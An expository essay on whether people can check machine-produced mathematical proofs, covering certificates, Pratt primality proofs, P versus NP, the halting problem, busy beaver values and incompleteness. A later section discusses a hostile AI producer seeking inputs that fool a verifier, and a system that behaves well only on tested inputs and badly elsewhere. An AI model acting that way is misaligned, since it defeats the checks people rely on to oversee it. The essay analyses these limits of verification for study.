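# Whether humans can verify machine-generated proofs of claims they cannot prove themselves

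## Finding a proof and checking one

A mathematical proof argues from assumptions the reader already accepts to a new claim, using steps that cannot lead from true assumptions to a false conclusion. Finding a proof is usually much harder than following it, so people may be able to check proofs they could never have produced. Machines have recently made this a practical matter. In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released what it presented as solutions, written by one of its models, to several hundred open mathematical problems. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and the posts around it that people had so far understood almost none of them.

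Computer scientists call the party that produces a proof the prover, and the party that decides whether to accept it the verifier. When the prover is a machine and the verifier a person, it helps to separate three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the person has good grounds for believing it, and whether anyone understands why it is true. A person can have good grounds for believing a claim even if no one understands why it is true.

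### Cole's factorisation

In the seventeenth century Marin Mersenne claimed that the number 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is prime. Édouard Lucas demonstrated in 1876 that it is not, according to PrimePages' *193707721*, but he did so without finding its factors. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, went looking for them. He knew that any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 on division by 1608, and with further conditions of this kind he sifted the first sixteen million numbers. He found nothing. (The smaller factor turned out to be about twelve times beyond that range.) He then tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, since x² − y² is always (x − y)(x + y). After more sifting he arrived at

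2^67 − 1 = 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783² = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

A person can check this by multiplying the two factors, which takes nine rows of long multiplication and an addition. According to Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, Cole needed "three years of Sundays" to find the factors, then convinced an audience of the American Mathematical Society in a few minutes by writing out the multiplication without a word. The historian Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, treats that scene as a legend handed down by the writer E. T. Bell, but the arithmetic holds whether or not it happened.

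The two factors are a certificate, meaning data that come with a claim and let a verifier confirm it by a fixed procedure. Somebody who holds the certificate does not need to trust Cole or know how he found the factors. Lucas's result was harder to check, because a sceptic had to understand the theory behind his test and then trust or repeat a long calculation. Neither man's work explained why these two primes, and no others, multiply to a number one short of a power of two.

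A computer can now factor Cole's number in a few seconds, as MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole* notes, but for larger numbers, finding the factors is still much harder than checking them. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of multiplying two primes of a thousand digits each. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed answer takes a split second. The encryption method RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring. Rumours of a fast factoring method circulated in November 2026, but Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) found no publicly demonstrated practical attack on RSA.

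### What a formal proof is

Few claims come with a certificate as simple as a multiplication. The general-purpose certificate in mathematics is the formal proof, a finite list of statements in an exact language, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a stated rule. The language, axioms and rules together make up a proof system. In 1931 Gödel wrote in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* that mathematicians had formalised large parts of their subject, so that one could carry out proofs "according to a few mechanical rules". One of the systems he had in mind, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for sets, is still the usual foundation of mathematics, in a version now called ZFC.

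Pratt's paper contains a proof system small enough to show whole. Its purpose is to certify that a number is prime, which looks harder than certifying that one is composite: a composite number has factors to exhibit, and a prime has none. The system has two kinds of statement. One is "p is prime". The other is a triple (p, x, a), which records progress towards that conclusion with the help of an auxiliary number x. There is one axiom and there are two rules:

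- **Axiom.** Anyone may write (p, x, 1), for any p and x.
- **Rule 1.** From (p, x, a) and "q is prime", write (p, x, qa), provided that q divides p − 1 and that x^((p−1)/q) does not leave remainder 1 on division by p.
- **Rule 2.** From (p, x, p − 1), write "p is prime", provided that x^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p.

Here is a formal proof that 5 is prime.

| Line | Statement | Reason | What the verifier computes |
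|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | Axiom | nothing |
| 2 | 2 is prime | Rule 2, from line 1 | 1¹ = 1, remainder 1 on division by 2 |
| 3 | (5, 2, 1) | Axiom | nothing |
| 4 | (5, 2, 2) | Rule 1, from lines 3 and 2 | 2 divides 4; 2² = 4, remainder 4 on division by 5 |
| 5 | (5, 2, 4) | Rule 1, from lines 4 and 2 | the same as for line 4 |
| 6 | 5 is prime | Rule 2, from line 5 | 2⁴ = 16, remainder 1 on division by 5 |

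A verifier can check the table line by line without knowing what the triples are for. The rules block any attempt to prove that 4 is prime. The last step would need the triple (4, x, 3), and Rule 2 would require x³ to leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. That happens only when x itself leaves remainder 1, and in that case Rule 1 forbids the step that leads to (4, x, 3).

The system's soundness means that it never proves a composite number prime. In general, a proof system, or a procedure for questioning a prover, is sound if it does not establish false claims, or does so only with a stated small probability. To show that Pratt's rules are sound, let k be the smallest positive exponent for which x^k leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Rule 2 makes k a divisor of p − 1, and the uses of Rule 1 exclude every smaller divisor, so k = p − 1. The powers of x then leave p − 1 different remainders,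 none of which shares a factor with p, and this is possible only if p is prime. Pratt also proved the converse, that every prime has a proof in the system, and *Pratt Certificate* contains computer-checked versions of both results.

So a verifier's confidence in line 6 depends on the arithmetic in the last column, which the verifier must redo for every proof, and on the soundness of the rules, which somebody has to establish once. If the rules are unsound, a person who checks the arithmetic perfectly still learns nothing about 5.

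The certificates are also short. Pratt showed that a prime p needs at most about 4 log₂ p lines, or roughly 13,300 for a prime of a thousand digits. Testing possible divisors one by one would mean going up to a number of five hundred digits. Writing a certificate is harder than checking one because it requires the prime factors of p − 1. Pratt's example, 474,397,531, has a proof of only 23 lines because he constructed it so that p − 1 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³. Mathematicians have since found the AKS test, which determines reasonably fast whether a number is prime without a certificate, but according to Wikipedia it takes more computation in practice than checking one of Pratt's certificates.

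### Checking always ends, searching may not

A type of question is decidable if one procedure always stops with the right yes or no answer. In any ordinary proof system, whether a list of lines is a formal proof of a given claim is decidable. The verifier goes through the lines in order and checks whether each is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the stated rules. The procedure always stops because there are finitely many lines and finitely many combinations of rules and earlier lines to try.

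"Does this claim have a formal proof?" is another matter. A program can certainly look for one. It generates every string of symbols, shortest first, runs the checking procedure on each, and stops when it meets a proof of the claim. If a proof exists, the program will reach it in the end. If none exists the program runs for ever, and at no moment does its silence show that there is nothing to find, since the next string might be the proof. Nor does a cleverer design always help. Alan Turing set out to show, in a passage that *godels lost letter* (2009) reproduces, that for a standard system of logic no machine can take any formula whatever and eventually say whether it is provable. (The obstacle is a close relative of the halting problem, the question whether a given program ever stops.)

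Even when a proof exists, listing strings is a hopeless way to find it. A proof of one thousand symbols is short, but an alphabet of fifty symbols gives about 10^1699 strings of that length.

### How fast a search could be

The search for a proof is finite if the proof's length is limited. In a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how long that search must take (Gödel, 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). He imagined a machine that takes a formula F and a number n and determines whether F has a proof of n symbols. Let φ(n) be the number of steps the machine needs in the worst case over all formulas. Gödel asked how quickly φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine.

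Gödel said that one can show φ(n) ≥ kn for some constant k. The logician Sam Buss mentions in a comment under another translation, *The Gödel Letter*, that he later published a proof of this. Gödel thought the consequences would be of the greatest significance if some machine came close to that minimum, or needed only about kn² steps. Machines could then do all of the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms, because one could pick n so large that if the machine found nothing, further thought about the problem would be pointless. For a proof of a million symbols, n² steps is a trillion, which would take about seventeen minutes on a computer doing a billion steps a second.

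He considered such a machine entirely possible. Trying every string takes a number of steps N that grows exponentially with n, so log N grows in proportion to n. He was therefore asking whether N steps could be reduced to roughly log N or (log N)². Reductions of that size occur elsewhere in arithmetic.

Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* says the letter's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. The letter came to light around 1989, after computer scientists had arrived at the problem on their own. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check within such a bound. Everything in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether everything in NP is in P.

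*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. A verifier can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method of finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Computer scientists call these problems NP-complete.

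The definition of NP guarantees a certificate for a "yes" answer but not for a "no". For example, there is no obvious short way to convince somebody that Facebook contains no such group of 300. Pratt's result was interesting partly because it showed that both answers to whether a number is prime have certificates. A composite number can be checked from its factors, and a prime from a proof that it is prime.

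Gödel's question, whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols, fits the definition, with the proof as the certificate. If P equals NP, one could efficiently find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow writes in a post collected under Computational Complexity's *A More Impressive Use of AI then Proving the Unique Game Conjecture* (2026).

### Why most people expect the gap to be real

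Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). Pratt described this view as widely conjectured as early as 1975. The evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. Gasarch gives two reasons to believe it. Many people have looked for fast methods for NP-complete problems and failed, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for all the others. He finds the second reason more persuasive but says that neither is a proof.

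The first of these looks weaker after October 2026. Many researchers had also believed the exponential-time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It says that every method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true, needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI then announced a faster method, with a computer-checked proof. Fortnow had not verified it himself but considered the hypothesis "toast". The failure to find a faster method had been poor evidence that none existed, though the new one is still very far from polynomial and so does not refute P ≠ NP.

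Evidence for the opposite view came a month later, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about computing with only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his field had regarded it as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's paper proves that the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs, takes more than polynomially many operations to compute.

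The two bloggers disagree about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP will come. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now feels one "is not far". Fortnow told his readers in December not to expect one soon. He argues in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that a proof has to exclude every possible fast algorithm, including ones that do nothing resembling a search, and that there is no viable approach to doing that. One commenter objected that Turing's theorem about halting also excludes every algorithm and has a simple proof. Another replied that excluding algorithms with no time limit is easier. That reply seems right and leaves Fortnow's point about missing methods standing, though it gives no basis for predicting when a proof will come.

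Whether P = NP has limited bearing on whether people can check machine-generated proofs. P ≠ NP would mean that no single method quickly finds every short proof, but it would not make any particular theorem hard to prove, and a machine could still find many proofs that people cannot. If P = NP, the method for finding proofs would not necessarily be fast enough to use. Either way, the work of checking a formal proof depends on its length, regardless of the effort that went into finding it.

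### Three things "cannot prove" can mean

A person who cannot prove a claim may just be unable to find a proof. Cole's audience was in this position. So was the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to solve certain equations even approximately. OpenAI's model produced a proof. After studying it for some weeks with colleagues and with help from another AI model, she was giving talks that explained it. Someone in this position can often verify the claim in full if the proof is short enough and they have the training to follow it.

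They may instead mean that no person could read the whole proof. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days and would make mistakes. Checking is still decidable, but a computer has to do it, so anyone who believes the result is also relying on the program and on whoever ran it.

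A person may also be unable to prove a claim because no proof exists from the axioms she accepts. The busy beaver number BB(230) is the largest number of steps that any program of a certain simple kind, with 230 internal states, can run before stopping. It is a definite whole number. Aaronson reports a result by Elliot Glazer that its value is independent of the ZFC axioms, so if those axioms are free of contradiction, no formal proof from them can establish what the number is. More computing power or a better prover would not help. A machine could offer a derivation from stronger axioms, and a person could check every line as easily as before, but she would also have to decide whether to believe those axioms.

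## What the halting problem rules out, and what it leaves open

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. His proof used the idealised computers now called Turing machines (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The theorem doesn't rule out verifying what a particular program does, or verifying the claims of a machine more capable than the person checking them, though people sometimes think it does.

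### Why no procedure decides halting

The proof assumes that a universal procedure exists and uses it to build a program that the procedure gets wrong.

1. Suppose a program H takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and correctly answers whether p stops on x.
2. Programs are text, so one program can take another's text as input, or its own. Write a program D that takes a program p and runs H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If H answers "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
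3. Give D its own text. If D stops, H must have answered "runs for ever", which is wrong. If D runs for ever, H must have answered "stops", which is also wrong.
4. So H is wrong about D, and no such H exists.

The argument builds a different D for each candidate H, so it does not produce a single program that every candidate gets wrong. For any one program and input, either a program that just prints "stops" or one that just prints "runs for ever" gives the right answer, though we may not know which. But no single procedure can handle every case.

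In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property, such as sorting every list correctly. This is known as Rice's theorem. It does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, which can be checked by counting the states.

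*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof. Suppose that a program with no output lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. To find out whether p stops on x, we can write a new program that takes an input y, runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs q on y. If p stops on x, the new program behaves exactly like q, so it has the property. If p does not stop, the new program never gives any output, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property would therefore decide halting too. If a program with no output has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

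### Claims that come with a proof

Turing's theorem applies to a verifier who receives only a program. If the program comes with a formal proof that it halts, or that it never does, the verifier only has to check that proof. Checking a formal proof is decidable, so the theorem does not rule it out.

If a program stops, the record of its run, which lists the contents of memory after each step, is a certificate that it stops. A verifier checks that each entry follows from the one before by the program's rules and that the last entry is a stopping state. A proof system with enough arithmetic to describe such records can turn any of them into a formal proof, so it proves every true claim that a program stops.

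The record may be far too long to read. A program that counts to 10^100 and then stops would produce a record that could not fit in the observable universe, although a short argument by induction proves that it stops. (A verifier who questions provers instead of reading a record has other options.)

If a program runs for ever, there may be no certificate that it does. Let T be a consistent proof system, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Suppose also that a program can recognise T's axioms, and that T has enough arithmetic to describe program runs. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a program M that searches for a proof in T that M itself never stops, and stops if it finds one. (A standard construction gives a program access to its own text.) If M found such a proof, it would stop, and T could prove from the record of the run that M stops.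 T would then prove both that M stops and that it does not. Since T is consistent, M never finds such a proof, so it runs for ever and T cannot prove that it does.

We have just proved that M runs for ever, but only by assuming that T is consistent. No amount of checking will settle whether a person who accepts T's axioms should also accept that assumption.

### No limit on the length of proofs

The length of a theorem gives no computable limit on the length of its shortest proof. If there were a computable function b such that every theorem of T with n symbols had a proof of at most b(n) symbols, we could decide whether any n-symbol statement is a theorem by checking every string of up to b(n) symbols, which the halting problem rules out.

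The trick used against H shows that no such procedure exists. If one did, we could use it to write a program E that takes a program p and outputs 0 if T proves the statement "p, given its own text, outputs 1", and outputs 1 otherwise. If E outputs 1 when given its own text, T can prove this from the record of the run, so E should have output 0. If E outputs 0, T proves that E outputs 1. But T also proves from the record that E outputs 0, so T is inconsistent. Both cases are impossible, so provability in T is undecidable and there is no function b.

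The conclusion holds for every computable function, however fast it grows. For example, T has theorems whose shortest proof is longer than a tower of exponents 10^10^10^… with as many tens as the theorem has symbols. We therefore can't guarantee that every theorem of T has a proof short enough for a person to read, or even for a computer to store, though the argument doesn't show that any theorem mathematicians care about needs a proof that long.

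### Shorter proofs from stronger systems

The length of a proof also depends on the system. In a 1936 note, *On the Length of Proofs*, Gödel compared systems of arithmetic of different orders. The first order covers only numbers, the second adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. He stated that, for any computable function, moving up one order shortens infinitely many proofs by more than that function. He gave no proof, but Sam Buss published one in 1994, measuring length in lines, as Gödel had.

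If we count symbols instead, the result follows quickly from the undecidability of provability, as Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971. Let S be a system and S⁺ a stronger one that proves some statement G that S cannot. For any statement C, S⁺ can prove "G or C" by proving G and adding a line, so the proof is hardly longer than C plus a fixed amount. Suppose a computable function limited how much longer the shortest proof in S could be than the one in S⁺. We could then compute a limit on the length of an S-proof of "G or C", and search up to that limit to decide whether S proves it. But S proves "G or C" exactly when S with the extra axiom "not G" proves C. This enlarged system is consistent, because S does not prove G, so provability in it is undecidable and no such computable function can exist.

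The philosopher George Boolos gave a concrete case in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It has five premises about a function f and a property D:

- f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2 for every x.
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)) for every n and x.
- The number 1 has D.
- If x has D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. This may look obvious, since 1 has D and, whenever a number has D, the next number does too. However, f grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. Boolos proved that any derivation of the conclusion in a standard system of first-order logic, which lets one say "for every object" but not "for every set of objects", has at least as many symbols as the value of f(4, 4).

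In second-order logic, which permits statements about all sets, the derivation takes about a page. Call a number reachable if it belongs to every set that contains 1 and that contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. An induction on n, with an induction on x inside it, shows that f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are. Since 5 is reachable, so is f(5, 5). The set of numbers with D contains 1, and it contains x + 1 whenever it contains x, so it contains f(5, 5).

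The conclusion follows by the rules of first-order logic, but nobody could ever write out the derivation for a reader who accepts only those rules to check. A reader who also accepts second-order logic can check the claim in a few minutes.

### What it took to prove BB(5)

The busy beaver numbers show how halting questions get harder as programs get larger. BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state Turing machine can take before stopping, if it uses only the symbols 0 and 1 and starts on a tape of 0s. Tibor Radó introduced these numbers in 1962 as a simple example of something no program can compute in general. If a program could compute BB(n), we could tell whether any such n-state machine stops by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never stops.

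Single values can still have proofs. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870. Half of this was old and easy to check. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after exactly that many steps, and anyone with a computer can run it. (A person working through one step a second for eight hours a day would need about four and a half years.)

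The hard part was showing that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. Aaronson explains in *Busy Beaver Updates* that this requires a proof for each machine that runs forever, and that Turing's theorem rules out any systematic method of finding such proofs. In 1990 the busy beaver researcher Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value.

There are about 16.7 trillion ways to write the rules of a five-state machine. The collaboration grouped together machines that differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use, which left 181,385,789 to examine. Its members wrote programs called deciders, each of which handles a large family of machines. Almost all the deciders that deal with machines that never stop look for a set of configurations, where a configuration consists of the tape's contents, the machine's position and its state. The set has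 to satisfy three conditions:

- It contains the starting configuration.
- One step from any configuration in the set leads to another in the set.
- No configuration in the set is a stopping one.

A machine with such a set can never stop. For instance, if a machine's first rule is "on reading 0, write 0, move right and stay in this state", the set of all configurations with a blank tape and the machine in that state meets the three conditions. The set is infinite, but it has a short description and a verifier can check the conditions, so it is a certificate that the machine runs for ever. Some machines that run for ever must have no certificate of this kind.

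Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many to simulate one by one. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

Readers of earlier work on busy beaver numbers often had to take the non-halting claims on trust. In his 1983 proof that BB(4) = 107, Brady reported that he had examined the last machines through "voluminous printouts" and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would halt. In 2008 Joachim Hertel claimed 900 handmade proofs for five-state machines, but Blanchard and colleagues don't know of anywhere he made them available.

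The anonymous contributor mxdys released the new proof in 2024. It is written in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a documented 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's model Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, for all but two machines. The last two were added by July 25.

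### Six states and beyond

The record-holding six-state Turing machine runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a tower of twos whose height is the number in Boolos's lower bound. Nobody could run the machine to its end, so anyone who believes it stops is relying on a mathematical argument about its behaviour.

Another six-state machine, Antihydra, computes a sequence that starts with 8. Each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. Antihydra runs for ever if and only if the running count of odd numbers never exceeds twice the running count of even numbers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an estimate, based on treating the sequence as random, that the chance of its ever stopping is about 5 in 10^224,394,395. They expect a proof to be very hard. The estimate is evidence that Antihydra runs for ever, but weaker evidence than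 the figure suggests, because they also note that bad probabilistic models can predict with probability 1 that a machine will stop when people have proved that it will not.

Once machines are allowed enough states, some of them never stop but the usual axioms of set theory, ZFC, cannot prove it. For example, one can build a machine that goes through every proof in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops. But Gödel showed that a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine never stops. Adding the axiom of choice does not help, because ZF and ZFC can prove that exactly the same machines never stop.

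*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the result relies on a claim by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has published no proof of it. Stefan O'Rear reduced the number of states to 748 in the same month, and Andrew Wade had reached 432 by August 2025. In October 2026 the record fell from 335 to 215 in ten days, with several contributors using ChatGPT or Claude. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine, dated 21 October, has a formalisation in Rocq.

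So if ZF is sound, its axioms settle BB(n) up to n = 5 and cannot settle it from n = 215 on. It is unknown where between these values the axioms first fail, but Aaronson has conjectured that they fail to settle it by n = 20. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Aaronson credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that ordinary arithmetic could prove ZF consistent if it were given the correct value of BB(215) as an extra axiom.

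### Is checking always easier than producing?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has used the halting problem to argue that verification is not, in general, easier than generation. Writing a program that stops is easy, since a single instruction will do, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops. A similar case outside computability theory is that multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that a large number is a product of exactly two primes seems to require factoring it.

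Several people replied that this leaves out what the producer knows. Somebody who writes a program that stops usually has a reason for thinking so, and can hand over the reason with the program. If the reason is too hard to follow, the verifier can send the program back and ask for a simpler one. The maker of the large number can likewise hand over the two primes, as Cole did with his factors. (Each prime can come with one of Pratt's certificates.)

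Both sides are right, because they are comparing different tasks.

| Task | How hard it is |
|---|---|
| Write some program that stops | Trivial |
| Say whether an arbitrary program stops, given only its text | Undecidable |
| Find a proof that a given program never stops | The search may never end, and there may be no proof |
| Check a formal proof that a given program stops, or never stops | Always ends, in a time that depends on the proof's length |

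Wentworth compares the first task with the second, whereas the saying that checking is easier than finding is about the fourth task compared with the third. His example does show that evidence matters, because a verifier who receives only the finished object may be worse off than its maker, particularly if the maker has thrown away the working.

Rejecting an answer and asking for another has limits too. It works well when any program that halts will do. But a mathematician who wants to know about a particular conjecture can't replace it with an easier one. They can ask for a different proof, but a short one may not exist.

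Wentworth also answered that a hostile producer would look for cases that fool the verifier, who then would not know to send them back. This is a serious problem when a person judges an informal argument, but much less of one for formal proofs, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false claim, even from a hostile producer.

Software security is a related case. If an AI system points out a flaw in code, a person can often confirm it. But the system may stop finding flaws while some remain. To show that none are left, the person needs an argument covering everything the code could do, as the BB(5) proof covers every later step of a machine that never stops.

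### Two impossibility claims about AI

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no AI system can have all three properties in the title. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain, and trusted by a group of people if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

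The simplest form of their proof is close to Turing's. Given an AI system A that always stops, write a program that runs A on the question of whether the program itself stops. If A answers yes, the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops. An accurate A cannot answer yes, because the program would then loop and the answer would be false. So the program stops, and people who trust A can prove this in a few lines, even though A cannot give that answer.

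The theorem holds for every system A, but the program on which A fails is built from A itself. A different system may answer correctly about that program and fail on the one built from itself. Under the definition, one such failure puts a system below human level, even if it outperforms every human on every question people want answered. The authors acknowledge that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances, and say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. The same construction works against a person. If a program loops whenever Alice certifies that it stops, she cannot correctly certify it, but Bob, who trusts her, can see that it stops.

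The human proof assumes that A is accurate, and it fails if A is not. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust in A to rest on theory, testing or both, and they do not require A to give reasons for its answers. If A supplies formal proofs, a person can rely on the proof checker instead of assuming that A is accurate. The theorem still applies to A and the checker together. It implies that some true claims will never pass the checker, but it gives no reason to doubt the claims that do.

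Their result about limited running time resembles Gödel's speed-up, in which an extra axiom makes a very long proof short. For any number of steps N, they construct a program that does not stop within N steps. An accurate A cannot establish this in fewer than about N steps, because the program would then stop within N steps, making A wrong. People who assume that A is accurate can prove it in a few lines, however large N is, because the assumption acts like an extra axiom.

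Gumbau Mezquita makes a broader claim, that nobody can algorithmically certify the safety of any genuinely general AI system. His central theorems, Rice's theorem and its relatives, show that no universal verifier can take an arbitrary program and decide whether it has a given safety property. They don't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, if we put any program inside a filter that blocks every output on a fixed list, we can prove that the combination never produces a listed output without knowing anything about the program inside.

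Gumbau Mezquita discusses filters of this kind, as well as "proof-carrying code", where a system must attach a formal proof of safety before it acts. He agrees that the verifier's job is then fast, but objects that the system loses some generality because it can no longer take safe actions that it cannot prove safe within the permitted limits. That loss is real, and it is also unclear whether anyone can define "safe" precisely enough for a proof. But the objection that certification limits a system is much weaker than a claim that certification is impossible.

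He also argues that even practical, limited verifiers can always be fooled. His theorem covers verifiers that see only how a system behaves on a finite set of inputs, and that approve it whenever all of that behaviour is correct. A system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly elsewhere will pass. This is a sound argument against relying on tests alone. But Gumbau Mezquita is wrong to say that any verifier that finishes in finite time must be limited to a finite sample of behaviour. A verifier can also read the program and a proof about it, and a finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. The BB(5) proof does this for every five-state machine that runs for ever.

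## Claims that need axioms the person has not accepted

Suppose Ruth accepts only Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard system for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Some claims she can state can be proved in ZFC, a system of set theory, but not in PA. After checking such a proof, she still has to decide whether to rely on ZFC's axioms.

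### Gödel's theorems and Löb's theorem

Let F be a consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic, whose axioms a program can recognise. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that F's language contains a statement that F can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel assigned a number to every statement and every proof, which turned "A has a proof in F" into a claim about numbers, Prov_F(⌜A⌝), where ⌜A⌝ is the number of A. Writing F ⊢ A for "F proves A", he constructed a sentence G for which

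F ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov_F(⌜G⌝).

The reasoning is then the same as for the program M that searches for a proof that it never stops. If F proved G, it would also prove Prov_F(⌜G⌝), and therefore ¬G. So F does not prove G, which means G is true. Gödel needed slightly more than consistency to show that F does not prove ¬G either. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence.

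The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that any statement has a proof in some system, if only one that includes it as an axiom. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths have no proof at all, though people often read it that way. But Ruth needs a system that she has reason to believe.

The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. Let Con(F) be ¬Prov_F(⌜0 = 1⌝), the statement that F does not prove 0 = 1. The argument that a consistent F does not prove G is elementary enough to carry out within F itself when F is a system such as PA or ZFC, so F ⊢ Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. Such a proof would be poor evidence of consistency anyway because, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent system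 proves everything, including its own consistency.

The reflection principle for F is the assumption that whatever F proves is true. In symbols it is the collection of all statements

Prov_F(⌜A⌝) → A.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that F proves very few of these implications: if F ⊢ Prov_F(⌜A⌝) → A, then F ⊢ A. Suppose that F proves the implication but not A. Then F with the extra axiom ¬A is consistent. This enlarged system proves ¬A, so by the implication it proves that F does not prove A. That amounts to the enlarged system proving its own consistency, which contradicts the second incompleteness theorem.

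So F proves an instance of its own reflection principle only when it already proves A, and then the instance adds nothing.

### Goodstein's theorem

Gödel's sentences are long and artificial, but PA also fails to prove some ordinary statements about numbers, such as a theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944.

Write a number in base 2, then its exponents in base 2, then any exponents inside those, and so on. For example, 19 is 2^(2^2) + 2 + 1. To get the next term of the sequence, replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, we get the following.

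| Base | Term written in that base | Value | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. It reaches 0 too, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number.

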